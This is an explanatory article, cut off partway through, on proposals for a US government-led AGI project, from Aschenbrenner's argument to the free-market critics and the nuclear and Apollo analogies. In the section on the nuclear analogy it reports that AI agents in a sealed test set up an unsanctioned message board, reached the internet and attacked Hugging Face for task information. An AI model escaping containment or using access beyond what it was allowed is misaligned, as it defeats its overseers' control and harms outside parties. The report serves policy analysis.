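# Government-led AGI projects and the national-security case for secure AI development

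## What a government AGI project would be

A government AGI project is a state-directed programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The state might own the developers, hire them or merge them. At present, private companies build the most capable systems. Since 2024, a group of researchers, analysts and officials has argued that this cannot last, because the systems will determine military power and companies cannot protect them from foreign spies. Others want companies to stay in charge, or think that a race with China would defeat its own purpose.

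Whether a state should direct the development of the most capable AI, rather than leaving it to companies, is a separate question from whether one will. Someone can expect a government project and dread it, though people often answer both questions together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts such a project by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He insists that his main claim is a prediction, though he also thinks the project is the only sane option.

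### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ. One is Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker", software that a firm could bring on like an employee who works from home and assign to bookkeeping one week and coding the next. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Aschenbrenner worries, for example, that it could produce swarms of stealthy drones able to destroy a country's nuclear forces in a first strike.

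Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The American companies usually mentioned are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld one frontier model, Mythos, from the general public because of the model's skill at cyber operations. Anthropic gave it only to selected technology companies and to organisations responsible for critical software.

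Much of the security argument concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers. The files can be terabytes in size, but anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains. A rival can also gain some of a model's capability without its weights through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the stronger one's outputs.

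Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer reach a given capability with less computing power. One example would be a training recipe that gets the same result with half the chips, which a researcher could memorize and take with her when she leaves. Compute is the computing power itself, which depends on advanced chips and electricity. xAI is building clusters around Memphis with hundreds of thousands of graphics processors and power supplies measured in gigawatts, according to *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS.

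### How far a state can go

States have many ways to steer an industry before they own any of it. In rough order of control, with a case from American history for each:

1. Research funding. The state pays and leaves the researchers to get on with it. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for his atomic research, and by Aschenbrenner's account he waited months for it.
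2. Procurement. The state buys what a company makes and has a customer's influence over the product. Boeing and Lockheed Martin supply the US military in this way. Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government, but it develops and sells airliners as it likes.
3. Regulation and audits. The state sets conditions on private work and checks that companies meet them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 still governs the use of nuclear energy in the United States. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, recommends it as a precedent for AI legislation in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024).
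4. Directed contracts. The state decides what companies will build and supervises them while they build it. Roosevelt brought DuPont and Union Carbide into the atomic bomb programme on these terms because, Poneman writes, the federal government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to do the job itself.
5. An equity stake. The state becomes a part-owner. It did so in the First Bank of the United States in 1791, and in 2025 the Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel.
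6. A merged public-private consortium. Several developers pool their people and machines in one programme that the state coordinates. The nearest standing example is the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, which groups of companies and universities operate under contract. It is a loose match, since nobody had to persuade commercial rivals to give up their separate products.
7. Nationalisation. The state takes ownership of a company or its assets, or takes over the work outright. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, replaced the private contractors who had screened airline passengers.

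The equity stake is hard to place on this scale, because a shareholder without board seats has less control than a regulator who can forbid a product. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026), a summary of a newsletter essay, notes that the government has no reported board seats at Intel and compares the deal to a grant with some upside.

A government can also control AGI development without owning the companies involved. The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president direct private production for national defence, for instance by requiring contractors to fill government orders first. It also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that a president might use this power over distribution to reserve scarce computing resources for a government project.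 No other developer could then train a frontier model, though the companies would still belong to their shareholders. That reading of the law is contested, especially if the president acted without Congress or the courts.

For this reason some writers prefer the term "soft nationalisation". The research group Convergence Analysis uses it in *Soft nationalization* (2024) for a process in which the government adopts one policy measure after another as its security worries grow, with a full takeover as the last resort. The Cairo Review describes a similar progression. The government first demands information, through reports and model evaluations, and then a say over what companies may train or release. Next it draws them into classified work until each side depends on the other. Seizure becomes a serious option only if all these steps fail or there is a crisis.

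Government control over a company's AGI project can vary by degree, so Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney set a threshold for their forecasting exercise, *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. A project counts as the government's if the government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and acquires the finished model so that it can deploy its own copy as it sees fit. Officials need not choose the training data or be present day to day.

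This is a strict test. If the White House received daily reports on a training run and could halt it on safety grounds, but let it proceed and the company released the model itself, the project would fail the test because the government never acquired the model. A project under a law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model would also fail, because the company would still decide what to train. Under this test, government funding, ordinary procurement, regulation and a minority stake would all leave an AGI project private.

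Anderson-Samways and Delaney then asked six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy how likely such a project was. The question concerned the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, and it assumed that someone would build that system in the United States by the end of 2035. On average the participants gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would be the one to build and acquire it. They divided the 34% among five forms:

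| Form | What happens | Chance | A doubt that participants raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Single contractor | One company willingly signs a contract to build the system | 9% | The government may not want to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | One state laboratory does the work from start to finish | 4% | State laboratories are far behind in talent and compute |
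| Nationalisation | A company begins the work and a state laboratory completes it | 4% | Employees may resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion | The state forces one company to build the system | 3% | Companies are trying to build it anyway |

I would not lean hard on the 34%.

Eleven people produced the estimate, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. Their views barely changed after three hours of discussion and historical data. The policy specialists averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for a differently worded question about "transformative AI" was 13% in 2025.

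The historical data are also mixed. Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted 35 American technologies into overlapping classes and applied their test to each. The government led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the notable advances in AI, so what the data imply for AGI depends on which class it resembles more. One participant noticed that the data included no case of nationalisation. The familiar American seizures were of operating businesses such as railways, and they offer little guidance on taking over a technology that is still being invented.

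### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Advocates and critics both cite two precedents. The first is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The National Park Service dates it from 18 June 1942 to 25 August 1947, although the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over responsibility for atomic work after Congress created it in 1946. The project cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was $148 million. Spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP.

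The Army ran the Manhattan Project through the Manhattan Engineer District, which was commanded by General Leslie Groves and built whole towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years. Nobody knew which route to a bomb would work, so the project paid for two, enriching uranium at Oak Ridge and producing plutonium at Hanford. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers, most of them outside laboratories. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's factories and workforce to those of the whole American car industry.

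Almost no one outside the project knew what it was for. Los Alamos did not appear on maps, and its scientists lived there with their families behind fences. An Army counterintelligence officer, Major John Lansdale, built a network to watch the sites and clear the workers. Groves later wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited funding while still knowing very little about the project. The secrecy ended on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

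Apollo, the programme that landed Americans on the Moon, was civilian and run publicly. NASA ran it, announced launches in advance and broadcast the first landing live. Private contractors built the hardware: North American Aviation made the command module, Grumman the lunar module and Boeing the first stage of the Saturn V rocket. Congress agreed to fund the programme in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, and the last crew landed in December 1972.

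The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of Apollo at $19.4 billion over fourteen fiscal years, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. That is more than four times the cost of the Manhattan Project, but Apollo took much longer, and both projects peaked at 0.4% of GDP, Apollo in 1966. Apollo's peak share of federal spending was higher, at 2.2% compared with 1% for the Manhattan Project.

The Manhattan Project had one end product, a bomb, with a clear test of whether it worked and only one customer. An AGI project may have no agreed end point, and private firms would also want to buy what it made. Outsiders might not notice when an AI system crossed the threshold that matters, whereas anyone with a television could watch NASA reach Apollo's goal.

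### Who holds which view

Aschenbrenner is the best-known advocate of a national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the same comparison in July 2025. In the CSIS article, a serving major general and a think-tank scholar argue that the Army should help build and guard the infrastructure while industry supplies much of the technology.

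The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants to leave development to competing companies and rejects soft nationalisation as firmly as hard nationalisation. Poneman takes a middle position. He thinks the Manhattan Project is a poor model for AI because the money and expertise are in the private sector, but he wants the national laboratories to work closely with companies under a comprehensive law.

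In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that an American bid for dominance could provoke China and set off an arms race. Some safety researchers go further and want states to build the means to halt frontier development by international agreement.

Other writers focus mainly on what will happen. Convergence Analysis expects government control to grow step by step, but says it is not recommending this. The Cairo Review expects the leading American companies to stay in private hands while the state increasingly treats them like defence contractors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* starts from the possibility that a project will happen whether or not it should, and examines how to prevent a careless one from damaging the national security it was meant to protect.

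## The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that he would almost never want the government heavily involved in an industry, and that he felt the same about AGI until he worked at OpenAI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. Soon afterwards, in June 2024, he published *Situational Awareness*, which took the idea of a national project from Silicon Valley gossip into mainstream security debate.

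### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner does not number his premises, but there are six.

1. AGI is near. AI systems have improved steadily as developers trained them with more computing power and better algorithms. Aschenbrenner extends the trend and expects systems that can do AI research themselves. A hundred million copies working on the problem might make ten years' progress in one, which takes him from AGI to superintelligence by 2030.
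2. Superintelligence will decide the military balance. He thinks the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. An air-defence network, for example, is no use against an enemy that can take over its software, however good its missiles are.
3. A lead of a few months will matter. Aschenbrenner expects a century's worth of technological progress within a few years. If it took five years, a country six months behind would face what is now a ten-year gap.
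4. Companies cannot keep out a foreign state's spies. Once China's security ministry makes stealing the weights its top priority, a private company probably cannot stop it. Adequate protection would mean extreme vetting, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave the job, and work inside a SCIF, the kind of sealed facility where officials handle secret intelligence.
5. No chief executive should command such a weapon. If AI systems had replaced most of a company's staff, its head might be able to overthrow the government without needing anyone's cooperation. Aschenbrenner would rather rely on courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, since these have restrained governments for centuries. The special governance structures of AI companies, he notes, collapsed at their first test.
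6. Only a state can spend part of its lead on safety and stop the technology from spreading. Suppose safety tests on a new model are ambiguous and a three-month pause would settle the doubts. A company that paused alone would lose ground to its competitors, while a single national project could afford the delay if it was far enough ahead. A state could also offer other countries a share of the benefits for giving up their own projects, and enforce the bargain.

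He concludes that the state has to take charge. Imagine, he writes, "if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise."

Aschenbrenner thinks the security problem alone would justify a government project, because a successful theft defeats the other safeguards. A company might hold a model back for months of safety tests while a foreign government ran a stolen copy without any. This is a good reason to protect the model, but it supports a government project only if the government could not protect the model equally well by helping the company that owns it.

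### Forecast and recommendation

As a forecast, the argument requires much less than all six premises. Officials only have to believe that superintelligence would win a war, even if they are wrong, and be frightened enough to act.

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to respond to AI as it did to Covid-19, slowly at first and then suddenly. In late February 2020 American leaders were still playing down the virus, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had committed more than a tenth of GDP. He sees a similar pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but an American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. He expects AI to produce shocks too, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a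 leading company.

Both cases show that the US government can move fast when it is alarmed, but they are less useful for predicting what it does next. During the pandemic, it funded private vaccine developers and ordered doses in advance, without merging the developers or taking them over. Aschenbrenner's dates for the start of the project, late 2026 to 2028, have not yet passed.

Aschenbrenner's recommendation depends both on the dangers being real and on officials handling them better than supervised companies would. He is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he prefers it because he thinks the alternative, in which start-ups make these decisions under commercial pressure, amounts to hoping for the best. Someone could accept every danger on his list and still disagree that a government project is the better option.

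He does connect the two claims at one point, arguing that if a project is inevitable, it should start early, because officials would need a couple of years to vet staff, prepare a secure site and build a working organisation out of rival companies. If they stepped in only at the end, he says, the secrets would already be lost. This is reasonable if the project is inevitable, but if the chance is closer to the 34% that Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants gave, an early start might create a project that would otherwise never have existed. A widely read prediction can also help bring about what it predicts, and The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reads Aschenbrenner as both expecting a new Manhattan Project and calling for one.

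Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest. In a biographical note published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he describes himself as the founder of Situational Awareness LP, an investment firm focused on AGI. Such a firm gains if other investors come to share his view that AGI is close. It could also gain if Congress spent trillions of dollars on chips and power, but it might lose if the state seized a company whose shares it held. His interest is a good reason to check his timelines against other people's, because so much of the argument depends on them, though it has less bearing on whether a start-up can keep out Chinese intelligence.

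### The form he expects

Aschenbrenner does not expect the military to employ AI researchers directly, though he does not rule it out. He compares the likely relationship to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The government would form a joint venture with the AI companies and the cloud providers that supply their computing power, through defence contracts or something similar. The companies would merge "voluntarily", a word he puts in quotation marks. He cites as precedent the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which he also calls "voluntary".

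A core team of a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. Congress would have to pay for much of this. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was hidden even from the vice president, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials.

He wants allies involved too. His model for the inner group is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against third parties without each other's consent. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, while Japan and South Korea would bring their place in the chip supply chain. Other democracies would add industrial capacity. Countries outside the group, including non-democracies, would get the peaceful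 benefits of superintelligence and a promise that nobody would use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dual-use (civilian and military) applications. That is a large concession, because a country that accepted would lose its best means of responding if the promise were broken.

Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over, as companies have done with earlier government and military technology. He points out that the government was the first to harness a nuclear chain reaction, yet private nuclear power flourished in the 1960s and 1970s. Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

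However, Boeing's airliner came after its bombers, whereas AI companies already sell products built on their most capable models. Investors fund the next model partly because the last one sold, so a project that reserved the best systems for defence would put some of that funding at risk.

### The Commission's recommendation

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* with the unanimous support of its 12 members. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

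It proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with the money to pay for them. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give items that AI development needs a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. A manufacturer with a DX order for electrical transformers, for example, has to fill it before its commercial orders, even if those came first.

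The Commission gave its reasons in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It argued that some technologies favour whoever develops them first, and that leadership in AI could change the global balance of power or give one side an advantage in an Indo-Pacific war. The United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models at the time, but the commissioners worried about how fast China was moving. They cited an estimate that state-led investment in Chinese chipmaking had passed $150 billion since 2014.

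These are good reasons to want an American lead in AI, but they do less to justify a race to AGI in particular. The chapter covers China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its military uses of the technology, but it offers no evidence that Beijing was trying to build AGI. The Commission's definition of AGI is also confused. It requires a system to be at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and also to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched a competent lawyer, chemist and programmer might meet the first standard but would fail the second, so officials running the programme could not tell from this definition when they had finished.

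The Commission's evidence on whether state programmes work comes from China and is mixed. A national project produced China's atomic bomb in 1964, and sustained state support helped Chinese companies take a clear lead in advanced batteries. But the chapter cites researchers who found that most of the government's "guidance funds", which steer capital to favoured industries, fell short because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy, poor management and a lack of market discipline. An American programme would presumably run some of the same risks, though working through contracts might reduce them.

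The recommendation did not include a budget or name an agency to run the programme. It also did not cover protecting the model weights from theft or keeping control of a system that exceeded the best human minds.

Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. When the interviewer raised loss of control, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, and that there were risks to confront along the way. His answer assumes that whichever government builds the system will control it, but the concern about loss of control is that neither government might be able to.

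Kuiken also argued that the United States should not wait for proof that China is ahead. Intelligence agencies might notice too late, so it was safer to assume that China could surprise everyone at any time. This is a good reason to watch China closely, but it is less convincing as a reason to race, because officials in Beijing could use the same argument to justify racing the United States, on equally little evidence.

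### Gladstone AI's plan

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. They spent a year studying how a national superintelligence project could succeed or fail and published their results in April 2025. They interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, former special-forces operators, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers and data-centre builders. In November 2024 they visited a data centre with a team of former special-forces and intelligence personnel to see how a hostile state might attack it.

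Their sources are mostly anonymous, and they redacted long passages on attacks and countermeasures. Both choices are defensible, but outsiders can check little of what they heard. People who made careers in espionage and sabotage, or who had come to distrust their employers, may also see threats more readily than the typical person in the industry.

Harris and Harris think that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Unlike the Commission, they therefore want the United States to delay China's progress and secure its own research before pushing on towards a superintelligence that people can control. Until the companies are secure, they argue, faster American progress helps China at least as much as it helps the United States. If they are right, the Commission's plan to pay companies to go faster, with no conditions on security, could help China reach AGI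 sooner.

They argue that a large American lead is worth having whichever danger worries you most. Someone afraid of AI weapons wants the United States to have them first. Someone afraid of losing control of AI wants time to develop the tools for keeping it, and someone afraid of concentrated power should fear a system under Xi Jinping's personal command more than one under American checks and balances. They caution that if the project nears superintelligence before the control tools exist, pressing on could create more problems than it solves. Until those tools exist, they would have the project build only the narrowest systems that preserve the American lead.

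On the practical questions, Harris and Harris are more specific than Aschenbrenner or the Commission:

- If one department oversees the project, it should probably be the Department of Energy, which knows about supercomputers, secure infrastructure and non-proliferation. The intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command would support it.
- AI companies would do the technical work in a public-private partnership. The government would supervise from above and watch three matters closely: security, control of the AI systems, and the integrity of the chain of command.
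- Investors would share the profits from any model that the project could safely sell, and might get favourable tax treatment.
- The people overseeing the project would talk directly to its researchers, with legal protection for whistleblowers, so that managers could not filter bad news.
- Checks on whoever is in charge would exist from the start, including a way to halt development after a serious breach or a failure of oversight.

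The limits on the government's role came from the interviews. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. They thought frontier AI moves too fast and depends on committing talent and money at short notice.

The profit-sharing idea is a response to the cost. The New Atlantis points out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo, at their peaks, each took a share of GDP that would now come to about $100 billion a year. Harris and Harris expected the large cloud companies to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, most of it related to AI, and a secure national project would cost significantly more each year. Congress might appropriate that much after a terrifying demonstration of what AI could do, but Harris and Harris suspect it would then be too late to start a project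 with reasonable security.

For that reason, many of their proposals do not depend on a national project. They want the government to help pay for small prototypes of secure computing systems, starting with as little as one graphics processor, so that specialists can attack each version and fix its flaws before anyone builds it at scale. They also want US factories to make more of the transformers, power supplies and cooling equipment that now come from China.

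A national project could not be kept secret the way Los Alamos was. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its electricity use would reveal it, so China would know about it from the beginning and would probably try to catch up and to sabotage it. Harris and Harris reply that private development of superintelligence already invites sabotage. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the present course is safe, but it does not settle whether China would react more violently to an openly declared government project, particularly one whose first task was to hold China back.

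### Democratic control

Another argument for nationalisation does not depend on China. Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, makes it in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), a reprint of his column for the news site Zeteo. In his view, a few rich men control a weapon of mass destruction that could also take away millions of people's jobs. He sees this as a contest over sovereignty that the public must win, and he wants the American left to get used to the idea of taking industries away from their owners.

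Part of Ackerman's evidence comes from AI companies. He cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also cites a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would have regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads the bill as permission to hurt anyone below the threshold. That reading is unfair, because a rule about when to block a release does not make smaller harms legal.

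He is more persuasive about the position of everyone outside the companies. The researchers who talk about extinction may be right, or they may be exaggerating the technology's power ahead of share sales. Ordinary people cannot tell which, but either would be a reason to distrust the people in charge.

Many readers took the column for a bailout proposal, and one pointed out that France had paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman says he wants no compensation paid. He would use the Defense Production Act, but it does not give the president the power to transfer ownership of a company. The Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

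Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, remarked in early 2026 that a government project might be better. The remark is striking because he has so much to lose, though how much depends on the project's design. Ackerman's subtitle offers the owners only $20 and bus fare, while under the contractor model OpenAI could be the main contractor.

The democratic case and the security case support different kinds of project. To protect its secrets, a national project would restrict what its staff could say and what outsiders could learn. Voters could then hardly hold it to account, but Apollo's openness would be a poor model for a project whose work China wanted to steal. Harris and Harris recognise this conflict and accept that only a small group could make the major decisions. Ackerman objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and nationalising them on security grounds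 would tie them to it more closely.

### From importance to state direction

The weakest step in the security case is the move from the claim that AI is vital to national defence to the claim that the state should direct its development. Advanced chips are also vital to national defence, and the Commission's own chapter treats them as the foundation of the AI competition. Private companies such as Nvidia and AMD design them, and a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them. The US government responded with export controls and subsidies for domestic factories, but left the companies to decide what to design. Harris and Harris might answer that this has left the country dangerously dependent on Taiwan, but they propose to fix that with more American manufacturing, which would not require the state to direct chip design.

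Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence belongs with nuclear weapons rather than ordinary strategic industries, but he asks for much less state control than that analogy implies. Private companies make components for nuclear weapons but cannot legally possess a finished one. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner concedes that his version of the project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

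The Boeing comparison suggests less government control. The Pentagon decides what a stealth fighter must do because it is the only customer. An AI company has millions of other customers and can develop a more capable model whether or not the Pentagon orders one. A contract might let the government decide when to start and stop a training run and give it its own copy of the resulting model, or it might only give the government a discount. Aschenbrenner's "Project" could describe either kind of contract or a merged laboratory in the desert. The contract version is a compromise between private development and a state programme, and many people who would oppose the merged laboratory could accept it.

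Less drastic measures might also deal with many of the dangers he lists. The government could guard data centres and vet employees without choosing what a company trains. A law could reserve military uses for the armed forces. If the government ordered every American developer to pause at the same time, none would fall behind a domestic competitor by pausing, and the companies could stay separate.

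Aschenbrenner answers that regulation would be too slow. He grants that it may be appropriate if AI develops slowly, but in the year he imagines, the situation changes every week and officials make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. If ten years of research took one year, a regulator who needed three months to approve a decision would be acting on information that was two and a half years of research out of date.

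The same speed would also make a national project difficult. Merging rival companies, moving their researchers and building a trillion-dollar cluster would take years, so he wants the government to begin a couple of years ahead. His case is therefore strongest if the intelligence explosion is too fast for regulators but officials see it coming in time to prepare, though he expects them to be "incredibly late".

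## The case for leaving development to companies

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks slow officials are a reason to leave AI development to companies, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the government to start its project early because he expects officials to be slow.

### Competition

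Thierer writes that every major information technology eventually brings calls for the government to manage or even own it, on the grounds that it is too powerful to leave alone. For AI, one wave of calls followed the release of ChatGPT and another followed Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. In the second wave, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, and Trump officials reportedly discussed taking shares. OpenAI has itself offered the government a 5% stake, according to R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026). Thierer considers such stakes a form of nationalisation.

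Thierer's main argument is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Competing companies try many of them, and the market drops the failures. Officials running a project would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support, and would tend to choose the ones they already knew. He points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. A national project launched in 2018 might well have passed over OpenAI, then a small non-profit, and could not have included Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

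Thierer also expects the chosen companies to capture the officials who oversee them. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter later brought him in to deal with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the board could not be fixed and worked with other Democrats to abolish it. An AGI project that relied on three or four contractors would have the same reason to protect them from new competitors.

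Government control could also threaten free speech. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer warns that officials with similar power over an AI company could influence its models' answers on subjects such as a war or an election.

Most of Thierer's historical evidence concerns private companies under close regulation, so it counts against heavy regulation at least as much as against government ownership. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it abolished the board that controlled fares but kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates safety. A government could likewise let AI companies compete freely on products and prices while supervising the dangerous parts of their work. Thierer accepts generally applicable regulation, but he does not say what it should require of a company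 whose model could help someone attack a power grid.

### The cost of rules

The Trump administration argues more narrowly that regulation would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. In September 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept stricter rules. He replied that the country was ahead of China and should stay ahead, because "Whoever wins AI wins," according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile column in Common Dreams. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with him. Vice President JD Vance called such pleas for regulation a Trojan horse.

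Will Thibeau, a former executive at the defence software company Palantir, argues in Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026) that regulation could leave Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly, because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and small start-ups cannot. This is a fair worry about expensive rules that apply to everyone, but it has less force against rules that apply only to the largest training runs, which no small start-up can afford anyway.

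Some rules reduce the lead over foreign competitors more than others. If a company has to report each training run, it loses some staff time. If it has to wait three months before each release, it loses three months of sales, but its researchers can carry on with the next model. But a limit on training slows the research directly and helps any foreign competitor that ignores it.

The industry has also used the China argument when it served its interests. In 2018, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Eight years later, other technology executives were asking for rules, and the administration suspected them of self-interest too. A company can have selfish reasons to support or oppose regulation, so its motives are weak evidence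 for either side.

The administration has not consistently defended free markets. It took a 9.9% stake in Intel and a share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from chip sales to China. The American Conservative's *Copying China to Defend America?* objects that the Intel deal may make the company too big to fail, and that licensing exports rewards political connections over good products. The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared its task to the Manhattan Project. In May 2026, *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) said the period of limited intervention appeared to be over, though it described the signals as inconsistent.

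### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The case for a national project relies heavily on a comparison with atomic weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) says she thinks this comparison is leading to misguided AI policy, and several of the differences she describes matter for a national project.

The first difference is who makes the decisions. A president can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model. But voters choose the president and Congress can impeach him, whereas AI executives answer to investors. Like Aschenbrenner's argument about chief executives, this difference favours more government control. Gibbons adds that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, so giving him sole authority over AGI would do little to reassure them.

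A private company can also refuse government demands more easily than a state laboratory could. Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract after refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts found unlawful.

Nuclear weapons also do their harm directly, and they stay in military custody. AI does much of its harm later, when someone misuses a model that a company has released, and AI companies make their money from having as many people as possible use their models. A national project could keep its best models locked away, but it would then lose the customers who help pay for them. Customers can use a model through the company's servers without holding its weights, which makes this conflict less severe. A company can therefore guard the weights closely and still sell to millions of people,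 although a rival among those customers could try distillation, which means training its own model on the answers.

Another difference is that an AI system, unlike a warhead, can try to escape. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in what was meant to be a sealed environment. The agents set up an unsanctioned message board, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task. Military guards would not have stopped them. State custody helps prevent theft, but it helps prevent escapes only if the state is better than the company at containing software.

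Gibbons criticises the Manhattan Project framing too. She recalls that Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939 to warn that Nazi Germany could be building atomic bombs, and came to see the letter as his biggest regret. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project carried on. A national AGI project would also start from fear of a rival, and might be just as hard to stop if the fear proved wrong.

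AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that better supports the free-market side. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees, and a second-best model is still useful. If that continues, a crash programme has no decisive threshold to reach. Aschenbrenner would answer that an intelligence explosion creates one, because the first country to automate AI research pulls ahead of the rest. The history of the bomb cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how AI will develop.

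Gibbons wants regulation that applies to every developer, stricter test environments and, where necessary, delays to public release. "Corporate goodwill is not a sound policy option," she writes. Her argument weakens the case for copying the bomb programme, but it gives Thierer little support.

### Apollo and the moonshots

Several writers favor a middle course between a government takeover and the free market, in which the government plays a large role but companies still develop the technology. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) recommend the Apollo program as the model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat now at the research institute RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.

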